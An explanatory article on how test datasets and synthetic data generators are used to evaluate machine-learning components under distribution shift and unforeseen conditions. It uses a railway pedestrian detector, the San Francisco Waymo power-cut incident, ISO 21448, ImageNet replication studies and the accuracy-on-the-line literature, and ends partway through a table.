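# Test datasets and synthetic data generators for testing machine learning under out-of-distribution and unexpected operating conditions

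## What a test set assumes, and what "out of distribution" and "unexpected" mean

Developers use test datasets and synthetic data generators to check how a machine-learning component will behave in use. Such a component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system, such as finding pedestrians in a car's camera image or estimating a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Developers usually test it on examples whose answers they already know and count how often it is right. That count is a good guide to later performance as long as later inputs resemble the examples. Later inputs often differ, for example when fog comes down, a lens gets dirty, or a kind of vehicle appears that did not exist when the developers gathered their data. Engineers therefore collect test examples that are deliberately unusual and write programs that generate more.

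Suppose a camera sits at the front of a train, and a model reports whether a person is on the track ahead. Engineers gather 200,000 images from working trains, and people label each one "person" or "no person". A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels on 190,000 of these images, the training data. The engineers keep the other 10,000, the test set, out of training and use them only to estimate how often the model is right. If a railway institute published such a test set and rival suppliers all reported their scores on it, it would be a canonical test set, as ImageNet has long been for recognising objects in photographs. A test-data generator is a program that produces new test images on demand under conditions the tester sets, such as a person at 200 metres on a particular stretch of track, in heavy snow and low sun.

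The images matter more here than test cases do for ordinary software. A tester can check an ordinary program against its specification, but nobody writes a specification of what a person on a railway track looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that the training examples are themselves the specification of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

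### The assumption behind the score

Let x be an image, y its right answer, and P the probability distribution from which pairs (x, y) come. The railway cares about the component's error rate r under P, which is the probability that its answer f(x) differs from y. The estimate of r is the share of the n test examples that the component gets wrong. If the examples are independent draws from P, this estimate is right on average, and its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 200 mistakes in 10,000 images, the estimate is 2%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 2.3%.

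The narrowness depends on two conditions. The first is that the frames are independent. Ten thousand frames from twenty journeys carry much less information than ten thousand frames each from a different journey, since neighbouring frames show the same weather, light and often the same person. The second is that images from the train's operation next year also come from P. The interval holds only for P, however large n is.

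Statisticians abbreviate this pair of conditions to IID, for independent and identically distributed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, that developers often assume the conditions hold across training, testing and operation. This is also called the closed-world assumption. According to the National Academies committee, traditional machine learning has assumed a single distribution that never changes, and the algorithms built on that assumption break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

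A component's overall accuracy can fall when only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the railway component is right on 99% of clear images and 60% of snowy ones. If 1% of the test images are snowy, it scores 98.6%. In a week when half the images are snowy, it is right 79.5% of the time, even though its accuracy in each kind of weather is the same. Learning algorithms make this worse, as the National Academies point out, because they reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

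### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution can change in more than one way, and what a tester has to do depends on which way it changes. The joint probability p(x, y) of an image x and an answer y factors as p(x) · p(y|x), the probability of the image times the probability of the answer given the image. It also factors as p(y) · p(x|y), the probability of the answer times the probability of the image given the answer. Hodge and colleagues define each kind of shift by which factor changes.

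In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when the railway operator trains the component on daytime images and then runs trains at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but a person on the track should still be labeled as a person. Hodge and colleagues list several causes besides weather and time of day, including a worn camera mounting that begins to vibrate, a development sample that is unbalanced because some situations are too dangerous to photograph, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain. Testing for this kind of shift requires new images, which a generator can in principle make by darkening old images and keeping their labels.

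Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a person. The railway then closes the footpaths that led people onto the line, and the proportion falls to one in ten thousand. People look the same as before, so the component still detects 98% of them and still gives a false alarm on 1% of empty images. Before the closures, about half of its alarms were real. Afterwards, only about one in a hundred is real, and train crews will soon stop trusting the alarms. The tester can predict this drop without new images, using the two error rates and a reasonable estimate of the new p(y).

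Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class of object that was absent from the training data. This example doesn't quite fit the definition, because a class with probability zero in training has no earlier p(x|y) to hold fixed. It seems cleaner to treat a new class as novelty, which is defined below.

In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Many railway lines have refuges, small recesses beside the rails where track workers stand while a train passes. Suppose the operator used to label a worker in a refuge as "no person on the track", but decides after an accident to count him as a person. The images are the same, but some of the correct labels have changed. Someone has to relabel the affected images, because a larger test set would not help and a generator that copies labels from its starting images would produce wrong labels faster.

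Real changes usually combine these kinds of shift. Snow alters the pixels and also keeps pedestrians at home, so p(x|y) and p(y) change together. The definitions are most useful for asking whether a proposed test varies the images, the class frequencies or the labeling rules.

### Three ideas that writers often merge

"Out of distribution" (OOD) describes data that come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Strictly, the term applies to sources of images rather than single images, since one image has no distribution. When engineers call a particular image OOD, they mean that similar images are very rare in the training data. To say this, they have to decide what counts as similar and how rare is rare enough.

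An operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers from Thales, NASA's Ames Research Center, Airbus and a consultancy give an unusually careful version for aircraft in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues). They describe a domain by its parameters, the range of values each may take and, where it matters, how often the values occur. Some parameters concern the environment (temperature, rain, brightness), some the operation (altitude, speed), and some the health of the system, such as whether it has to cope with a failed sensor. The true domain is often smaller than the ranges together allow, because some combinations of values don't occur. In their takeoff example, the ranges allow an aircraft to start from a standstill at 15,000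 feet, where there are no runways.

They also give each layer of a system its own domain. Their takeoff component, for example, has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards. Too few takeoffs below sea level have been recorded for a model to learn from, so the designers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above, and the surrounding component must detect the remaining cases and handle them another way. A takeoff from below sea level is then outside the model's domain but inside the component's.

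Novelty, in the sense that matters for testing, is a kind of object or event that nobody specified when listing the operating parameters and that the training data did not contain. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings where a system will meet new objects, new vehicles or new diseases even while it stays inside its domain. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" a little differently, for data that satisfy every parameter on the list but should have been excluded, because the list lacks a parameter. In their takeoff example, the designers specified altitude and airspeed but forgot air temperature. In warm air the model receives a speed and altitude that look ordinary, and it gives an answer suited to a different situation. The new vehicle belongs in the domain and the warm-air takeoff does not, but checking the input against the list would not reveal either one. Kaakai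 and colleagues add that monitoring in operation may also miss such data, because if engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would have put it on the list.

The three ideas are easy to confuse, even in careful work. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples outside the training distribution as an example of unsafe and unknown situations, and samples outside the design domain as an example of unsafe and known ones. Both are fair examples, but neither pairing holds in general, as the railway shows.

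Suppose the design domain lists snow because the line runs through hills, but the engineers gathered all their images between April and October. Snow is then outside the training distribution, even though it was foreseen and is part of the design domain. The committee calls this data-to-real shift, a gap between the data and the domain that the data should have covered. A generator is most obviously useful here, because the tester can name the missing condition and ask for it.

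Night running is the opposite case. The cameras recorded around the clock, so the training data include 60,000 night images, and the component does well on them. But the operator forbids using the system at night because a train at line speed cannot stop within the reach of its headlights. Night images are therefore inside the training distribution but outside the design domain. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images will correctly not flag them, so the system needs a separate check that it is inside its domain, and a clock may be enough. Hodge and colleagues' diagram treats the model's region as an approximation of the design domain. They have one term for data outside the domain and another for data inside it that the model covers badly, but no separate term for data outside the domain that the model covers well.

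Then a maintenance firm starts using a low, battery-powered cart on which a worker lies face down to inspect the rails. It is noon in June, dry, on a permitted line, so every parameter is within its range. The cart and the worker are inside the design domain, but they are outside the training distribution and were unforeseen. The National Academies would have the operator run what they call an outer loop: notice the new object, collect images of it, retrain the component, and change the braking logic if necessary.

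| Situation on the railway | In the training data? | In the design domain? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, person walking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Night | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dense smoke, which the rules forbid | No | No | Yes |
| Worker lying on a new cart | No | Yes | No |

Only the last row is hard for a tester in principle. The committee noticed that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, because anyone who collects some will want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. In practice, testers can hold a few kinds of object out of training and test on those, but the results are informative about future surprises only if the held-out objects resemble them.

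### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the same arrangement had worked in smaller outages.

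The timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Signals began to go dark at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of those stops, the car then drove on by itself.

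People have since confused the number of stops with the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right if only 829 were there. The Voice of San Francisco reported the same correction from a Waymo spokesperson. The authority also counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which fits the filing because it is about 4% of the 1,593 stops. Not every stop involved a dark signal. Waymo also named ordinary congestion and erratic human drivers as causes but gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how many stops the confirmation requests caused. According to the authority, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

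None of the three ideas quite fits this case. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, so the images were not unfamiliar. Waymo intended the cars to operate there and had foreseen power cuts. But it had evidently not prepared for so many cars sending requests at once, which is not something an image can show. A test set of dark signals, however large, would have missed the problem because it would have scored each crossing separately.

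The problem is IID's assumption of independence. Suppose 800 cars each independently have a 1% chance of asking for help in a given minute. The assistants would get about eight requests a minute and almost never more than twenty. Now suppose a power cut raises the chance for all the cars together, say to 20%. About 160 requests would arrive each minute, and if the assistants could clear fifty, the queue would grow by 110 a minute. These figures are invented, but the real ratio of assistants to cars was low. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo employs about 70 remote assistants in all. Even if all of them had been on duty and none had been serving other cities, each would have had about twelve of the 829 cars.

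Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, called it an "operational management failure" in comments to Fortune (2025), rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right about where the fault lay, but the cars were designed to ask and wait, which made them all depend on the same small group of people. The railway equivalent would be a power failure that darkens forty stations, so that forty trains stop and call one control room. Finding such a problem in advance requires testing the fleet, the control room and the rule for asking together.

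A system can also fail in situations that anyone would expect on American roads, such as closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

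### Reliability, robustness and resilience

The National Academies committee used three terms from engineering to sort conditions by how far they depart from what designers expect. Reliability is a system's ability to perform well under controlled and expected conditions. Robustness is its ability to keep performing well under off-nominal conditions, and the committee's example is a slight shift away from the training distribution. Resilience is its ability to perform, or to recover, under conditions that nobody expected or predicted.

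Reliability, robustness and resilience can each be evaluated in two ways. Learner-centric evaluation measures how good the trained model is, and application-centric evaluation measures how the whole system behaves where people use it. The committee judged that machine-learning researchers have worked mostly on the reliability of models, have lately paid more attention to their robustness, and have left resilience "largely unaddressed". It found that work on application-centric methods had barely begun for any of the three. This is an expert panel's judgement rather than a count of papers, but the usual tools support it. An ordinary test set measures a model's reliability, and a set of synthetically distorted images such as LAION-C measures its robustness. Recovery is half of what resilience means, and labelled images can't measure it because they show only whether the component gave the right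 answer, not what happened in the minute after a wrong one.

San Francisco is a fair example. The Waymo driving model was reliable on dark signals and, judging by the 7,000 crossings, probably robust too. The system as a whole recovered, and rides resumed in most areas the next day, but only after requests had mounted for nearly an hour and people had decided to suspend service. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes were made to the system around the driving model to improve resilience.

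The three words have a weakness because they grade the size of a departure and how surprising it is on one scale. "Off-nominal" suggests a small departure and "unexpected" suggests a surprising one, but deep snow on the railway is a large departure that everyone expects, and the inspection cart may be a surprise even though it changes only a few hundred pixels. A supplier who reports that a component is "robust" should also say which shifts it withstood and how severe they were.

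### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers have a different scheme, set out in an international standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A camera component that works as built but fails to detect a person in snow has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. ISO 21448 calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification or the performance was inadequate. The public draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), explicitly states that this applies to functions that use machine learning.

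The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the vehicle to behave hazardously. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) lists the four resulting areas: known and safe (area 1), known and unsafe (area 2), unknown and unsafe (area 3), and unknown and safe (area 4). During development, finding a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the hazard moves it to area 1. Older practice already dealt with known dangers. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is new in that it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

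Neither question is about training data, so "out of distribution" does not correspond to any one of the four areas. Snow on the railway is known, so it belongs in area 1 if the component copes with it and in area 2 if it doesn't. The worker on the cart is unknown. If the component reports him as a person, he belongs in area 4, and the case will go unnoticed. The citywide power cut fits the scheme fairly well, because the standard's scope includes remote assistance wherever it can lead to safety hazards. One dark signal was in area 1. If a blocked ambulance counts as a hazard, hundreds of cars waiting on the same few assistants were in area 3 until that Saturday evening and in area 2 after it.

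*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) warns that when the four areas are drawn as a square, the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they carry. A shrinking area 3 therefore does not necessarily mean lower risk, since many very rare hazards may matter less than one that occurs every winter. The standard ultimately requires an argument that the residual risk is low enough, and for unknown scenarios that argument has to come from statistics-based testing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard does not explain how to measure the set of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

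*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the standard, although it expects developers to find scenarios by repeated experiment, still assumes they can arrive at a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes into service. Anyone who tests with a generator whose conditions are set by hand makes much the same assumption, since its settings are a list that somebody wrote. Such a generator can still uncover things its authors did not know. For example, testing may show that wet snow, low sun and a left-hand curve together hide a person whom the component would detect under any two of them, which moves that combination from area 3 to area 2. But the worker on the cart stays in area 3 until somebody thinks of that case or a train encounters it in service.

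## Why a standard test set does not cover operating conditions

Suppose the supplier of the railway component reports 98% accuracy on the 10,000 held-out images. The test set still has five problems, and solving one does not solve the others. It is too small to reveal rare failures. It contains few images of each unusual condition and none of most combinations of conditions. Its images share accidental cues with the training images, and they become outdated as the line changes.

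In experiments on thousands of models, those that scored higher on an ordinary test set usually scored higher on unfamiliar data too. This is the main objection to the case made here, because if the pattern always held, an ordinary test set would be enough for choosing between suppliers. However, researchers have found large groups of examples, including chest X-rays, for which it does not hold.

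### Rare failures

Let p be the probability that the component gets an image wrong, and suppose the test images are independent draws from its operating conditions. The probability that it gets n images right in a row is (1 − p)^n. If it makes no errors in the test, the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with that result is, by the usual 95% convention, the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

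Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A component that makes no errors on 50,000 test images may still have an error rate of 6 in 100,000. At that error rate, a component processing ten camera images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would make about two errors an hour. To show that the error rate is below one in a billion, the tester would need three billion images without an error. If the component made a single error, the tester would need about 4.7 billion.

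An approaching train takes hundreds of images of the same person, and the system can brake if the component recognises the person in any few of them, so a single missed detection need not cause an accident. But successive images are not independent. If a grey coat is hard to see against the ballast, the component may miss the person in every image until the train is too close to stop. The number of different people in the test set therefore matters more than the number of images. If one image in a hundred shows a person, 10,000 images contain at most about 100 people, and a component that finds all of them may still miss 3% of people in service.

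### The gap between 97% and one in a billion

The National Academies reported that the best image classifiers reach 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. They concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The conclusion is sound, but the two figures are less comparable than they look.

The 97.0% is almost certainly a top-5 score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The committee credits the figure to *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which reports a top-1 accuracy of 84.3%, where only the first guess counts. Top-1 is more relevant to a braking system, which has to act on one answer, and the top-1 error rate is about 16% rather than 3%. Neither figure transfers directly to the railway, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the railway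 component has two.

The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the error rates of neural networks with the failure rates that safety standards tolerate. In aviation, the strictest level allows about one failure in a billion hours, and the most lenient numbered target allows one in a thousand hours. Converting an hourly rate to a rate per decision requires knowing how many decisions the component makes per hour. Lohn calculates that a component processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 on each image to meet even the most lenient target. By the same arithmetic, one failure in a billion hours allows one error in 36 trillion images.

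IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, has a separate scale for safety systems that act only occasionally, measured in failures per use. Its strictest level allows about one failure in 10,000 uses and its most lenient about one in ten. An error rate of 3% would meet the most lenient level, and an error rate of 16% would meet none. The classifier falls far short of the strictest level whichever unit is used, but the gap may be a factor of a few hundred or of many billions.

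These targets apply to whole functions, such as braking, rather than to the components inside them. The National Academies therefore want engineers to build systems that are safer than their parts, for example by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lohn notes that car makers already have a rule that lets them build a function of the highest safety level from two independent components of a middle level.

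It is hard to establish with a standard test set that two sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy snow, which falls 1% of the time, and each sensor then independently misses 10% of people. Each still misses one person in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. To tell the two cases apart, a tester needs many recordings made in snow with both sensors running at once.

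The system could also hand over to a human when the component is uncertain or the input looks unfamiliar. A train, for example, can often stop and wait for instructions. Lohn's counterexample is a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger, which has to swerve or keep going whether or not its inputs are familiar. Testers of such systems need to know how well the component performs in unfamiliar conditions, because the system will have to act in them.

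### Small groups and combinations of conditions

If a component is right on 90% of 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The test set may have only 30 images of people in snow at dusk, and for the same accuracy on those, the margin is about 11 points. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the standard-error formula is unreliable for so few images. An exact calculation for 27 right answers out of 30 gives a range from about 73% to 98%.

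A tester can collect more images of a rare condition than its natural share, as long as they weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. About 860 images are enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within two percentage points. But if one ordinary image in 10,000 shows a person in snow at dusk, a railway would have to search through 8.6 million ordinary images to find that many. It could instead stage the scenes or generate them. A method called 3S Testing generates data in this way for small groups in tabular datasets.

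Extra images help only with groups that someone has already identified. In advice to the US Department of Defense on evaluating machine learning, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that a larger sample reduces the random error in a test score but not the bias that arises when the test set lacks part of the variety found in operation. The tester usually cannot tell whether that bias makes the score too high or too low.

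Combinations are a bigger problem because each added condition multiplies their number. If the railway lists ten conditions, such as light, rain, distance and clothing, and divides each into four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. With 30 images of each, the test set would need about 31 million images, and the result for each combination would still have the 11-point margin. At ten seconds an image, labelling them would take one person about fifty working years.

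Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, and many combinations, such as heavy snow in July heat, are impossible. More importantly, a component rarely needs ten conditions at once to fail. If failures come from pairs of conditions, the tester has to cover only 720 pairs of levels, and each image covers 45 of them. This reduces the testing needed, but it assumes that no failure requires three or more conditions together. If the component misses a person only when wet snow, low sun and a left-hand curve coincide, a test of every pair could fail to reveal it.

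If a model's performance changes smoothly with conditions, a tester who has tested light and heavy rain can skip moderate rain. This is probably safe for rain, but smoothness is hard to guarantee in general, and two conditions that look equally severe to an engineer can have different effects. When Lohn covered parts of photographs with blank patches, five well-known networks did worse with many small patches than with one large patch of the same total area. A tester who measured only the fraction of the image hidden would have treated both as the same condition.

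### Shortcuts that work in the test as well

The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a similar example, in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Researchers call relying on such backgrounds shortcut learning, and the relation between the background and the label a spurious correlation. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with the animal.

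A test set drawn from the same collection as the training images cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout that collection. Suppose 95% of the bear photographs show snow and 95% of the dog photographs don't. A rule that uses only the snow is right on 95% of the training images and about 95% of the test images. A model that recognises the animals themselves with 93% accuracy would score lower. In a summer forest, the snow rule would label every bear a dog. More test images from the same collection would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

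A cue that is usually right, such as snow for bears, can improve average accuracy, but the average does not show who is harmed by the mistakes. Using platform edges as a cue for people would do no harm if people on the railway were always near platforms. However, a component that relied on this cue would miss people on the open line, where trains run fastest.

Testers can look for shortcuts by altering backgrounds and checking whether the model's answers change, as the National Academies recommend, but they need some idea of which cue to alter. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows how important this knowledge is. It compared ways of correcting models that use shortcuts, and chose among the corrected models by their accuracy on validation data, which are examples set aside for that purpose. On the Follicles data set,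 models with similar validation scores differed noticeably in the final test, and some did worse than the uncorrected model.

The model that did best in validation still did best in the test, as long as the researchers had true labels for which images contained the known shortcut. When they replaced these labels with ones from SpRAy, an automatic method for grouping images by shortcut, choosing a model by validation score worked about as well as choosing at random. SpRAy may have picked up a different shortcut, apparently related to follicle size, but the researchers could not confirm this.

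### Change after collection

A test set reflects conditions at the time engineers collected it. Afterwards, track workers get new clothing, the operator replaces the cameras, and trees grow over the signals. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to revise the test set whenever their expectations about real conditions change.

Satellite images provide some evidence on how the passage of time affects models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 162 models trained to classify land use in images from 2002 to 2013. It compared each model's accuracy on held-out images from those years with its accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018. The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line relating the two scores accounted for 98.4% of the variation. But the later score was each model's accuracy in its worst region of the world, so the comparison mixes the effects of time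 and place. The result is a reason to expect that the more accurate of two models will remain so on later images, but it does not show how quickly the accuracy of either will fall.

Such a rate is difficult to measure in a working system. The operator would have to label live images for years without changing the model, but would want to retrain it if they noticed a decline. The alternative of collecting a fresh test set every year is also difficult, as researchers found when they tried to make a fresh copy of ImageNet.

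### The rebuilding of ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. By then developers had tuned their models on the same test images for almost ten years, and many people suspected that the scores were inflated. The team followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

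Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain this, since the margin of error on 10,000 images was at most about one point. Tuning to the old test set was also an unlikely explanation. The newest models' accuracy should then have fallen the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune. Instead, the models' ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

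Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not generalize to even slightly harder images. They had tried to prevent this difference by matching selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who, when shown an image and a label, say that the label fits. Images that nearly all workers accept are also easy for models, so the team picked new images whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old ones.

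In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The researchers compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, the results for those coins will match the first pile exactly, but about half of their next ten flips will come up tails.

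Similarly, many of the Flickr photographs that matched an ImageNet photograph had high selection frequencies partly by chance, because only ten workers had rated each one. Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for the Flickr photographs, although the Flickr photographs had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an average accuracy drop of 11.7 points remained unexplained. When they repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if chance in the ratings causes part of it.

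A later explanation is that many images have several valid labels, but ImageNet accepts only one. A photograph of a desk, for example, may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) gave each of 315 models as many guesses per image as the image had valid labels, and the gap between the old and new test sets shrank substantially. An earlier hand count they cite found several valid labels in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. That 4.4-point difference can account for at most 4.4 points of the drop. The explanation can cover more of the drop only if the new images with several labels are also more ambiguous than the old ones. That is plausible, and it probably overlaps with the selection-frequency effect, because workers are less likely to accept a doubtful label.

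Most of the models' 11-point drop now seems to come from images that were harder or had ambiguous labels, although it was originally read as a drop on equivalent images. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that image classifiers are fragile. It is still a good reason not to trust a single test set, and a stronger one than before, because a careful team tried to reproduce a distribution and missed by enough to move every score by more than ten points. The reason became clear only after another team remeasured. A railway that collects new images each winter could easily make a similar mistake and blame the component for the lower scores.

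### How quickly accuracy falls

Lohn disputed the common description of neural networks as brittle, which suggests excellent performance inside some boundary and collapse outside it. The error rates above are far too high for safety-critical use, even on familiar data. Lohn also tested for collapse by damaging 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blank patches, at ten strengths each. The accuracy of five networks mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the decline depended on both the damage and the network.

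The speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 showed a similar pattern in published results. It got about 3% to 5% of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading the news, but 22.9% with Indian accents and 21.6% in noisy places. Human transcribers got 22.2% wrong with Indian accents and 11.8% in noisy places.

Average accuracy over 1,000 photographs can decline gradually as fog thickens even if the network fails abruptly on each photograph, at a different strength of fog for each. Testers who measure a few strengths therefore can't safely interpolate how the network will do on a particular photograph. The finding of a gradual decline also concerns damage that makes a picture harder for everyone. A model that relies on snow to recognize bears would misidentify a bear in a summer forest, even though a person could see it clearly.

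### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues provide the strongest defence of the standard test set. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. They first applied the probit transform to the accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a rise from 98% to 99% appears larger than a rise from 60% to 61%.

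When models' accuracy on a changed test set is plotted against their accuracy on the standard one, the points usually fall close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNet and a rebuilt version of it, and for 99.0% when the changed test set was CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it. On this evidence, a developer can improve a model's results in fog by improving its accuracy in general.

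Even a perfect linear relationship between models' accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy in new conditions does not replace a test in those conditions. The two accuracies are rarely equal, and someone has to test several models on labelled snowy images to find out whether 98% on clear images corresponds to 85% in snow or to 60%. The relationship is mainly useful for ranking models. A railway can use standard test scores to help choose between two suppliers, but a regulator cannot use them to determine how often the component fails in snow.

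The team's mathematical explanation also indicates where to expect trouble. They consider two classes of points in a space of d dimensions, each class scattered evenly around its own centre. In the new conditions, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α, the scatter changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

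Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the random movement hardly affects it. The result therefore requires the change in conditions to be unrelated to what the models have learned. A shortcut breaks this requirement, because the cue that changes is the one the models use.

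Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including Camelyon17, a task of detecting breast cancer in tissue images. Its unfamiliar images come from a hospital that contributed no training data and that stains and photographs tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Lohn's gradual decline does not hold here either, since some of these models fell to the level of guessing after a change of hospital.

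### Subsets where the relation reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argued that the line relating accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is partly a product of averaging. They searched the unfamiliar test sets for groups of examples on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. For each data set, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which examples each model got right. They then used a program called OODSelect to find a subset of a given size on which the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was as low as possible, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

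The chest X-ray task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality, and the unfamiliar images came from a separate hospital system. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 unfamiliar images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. For each data set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Data set | Task | Unfamiliar examples | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
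| Chest X-rays | Any abnormality | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
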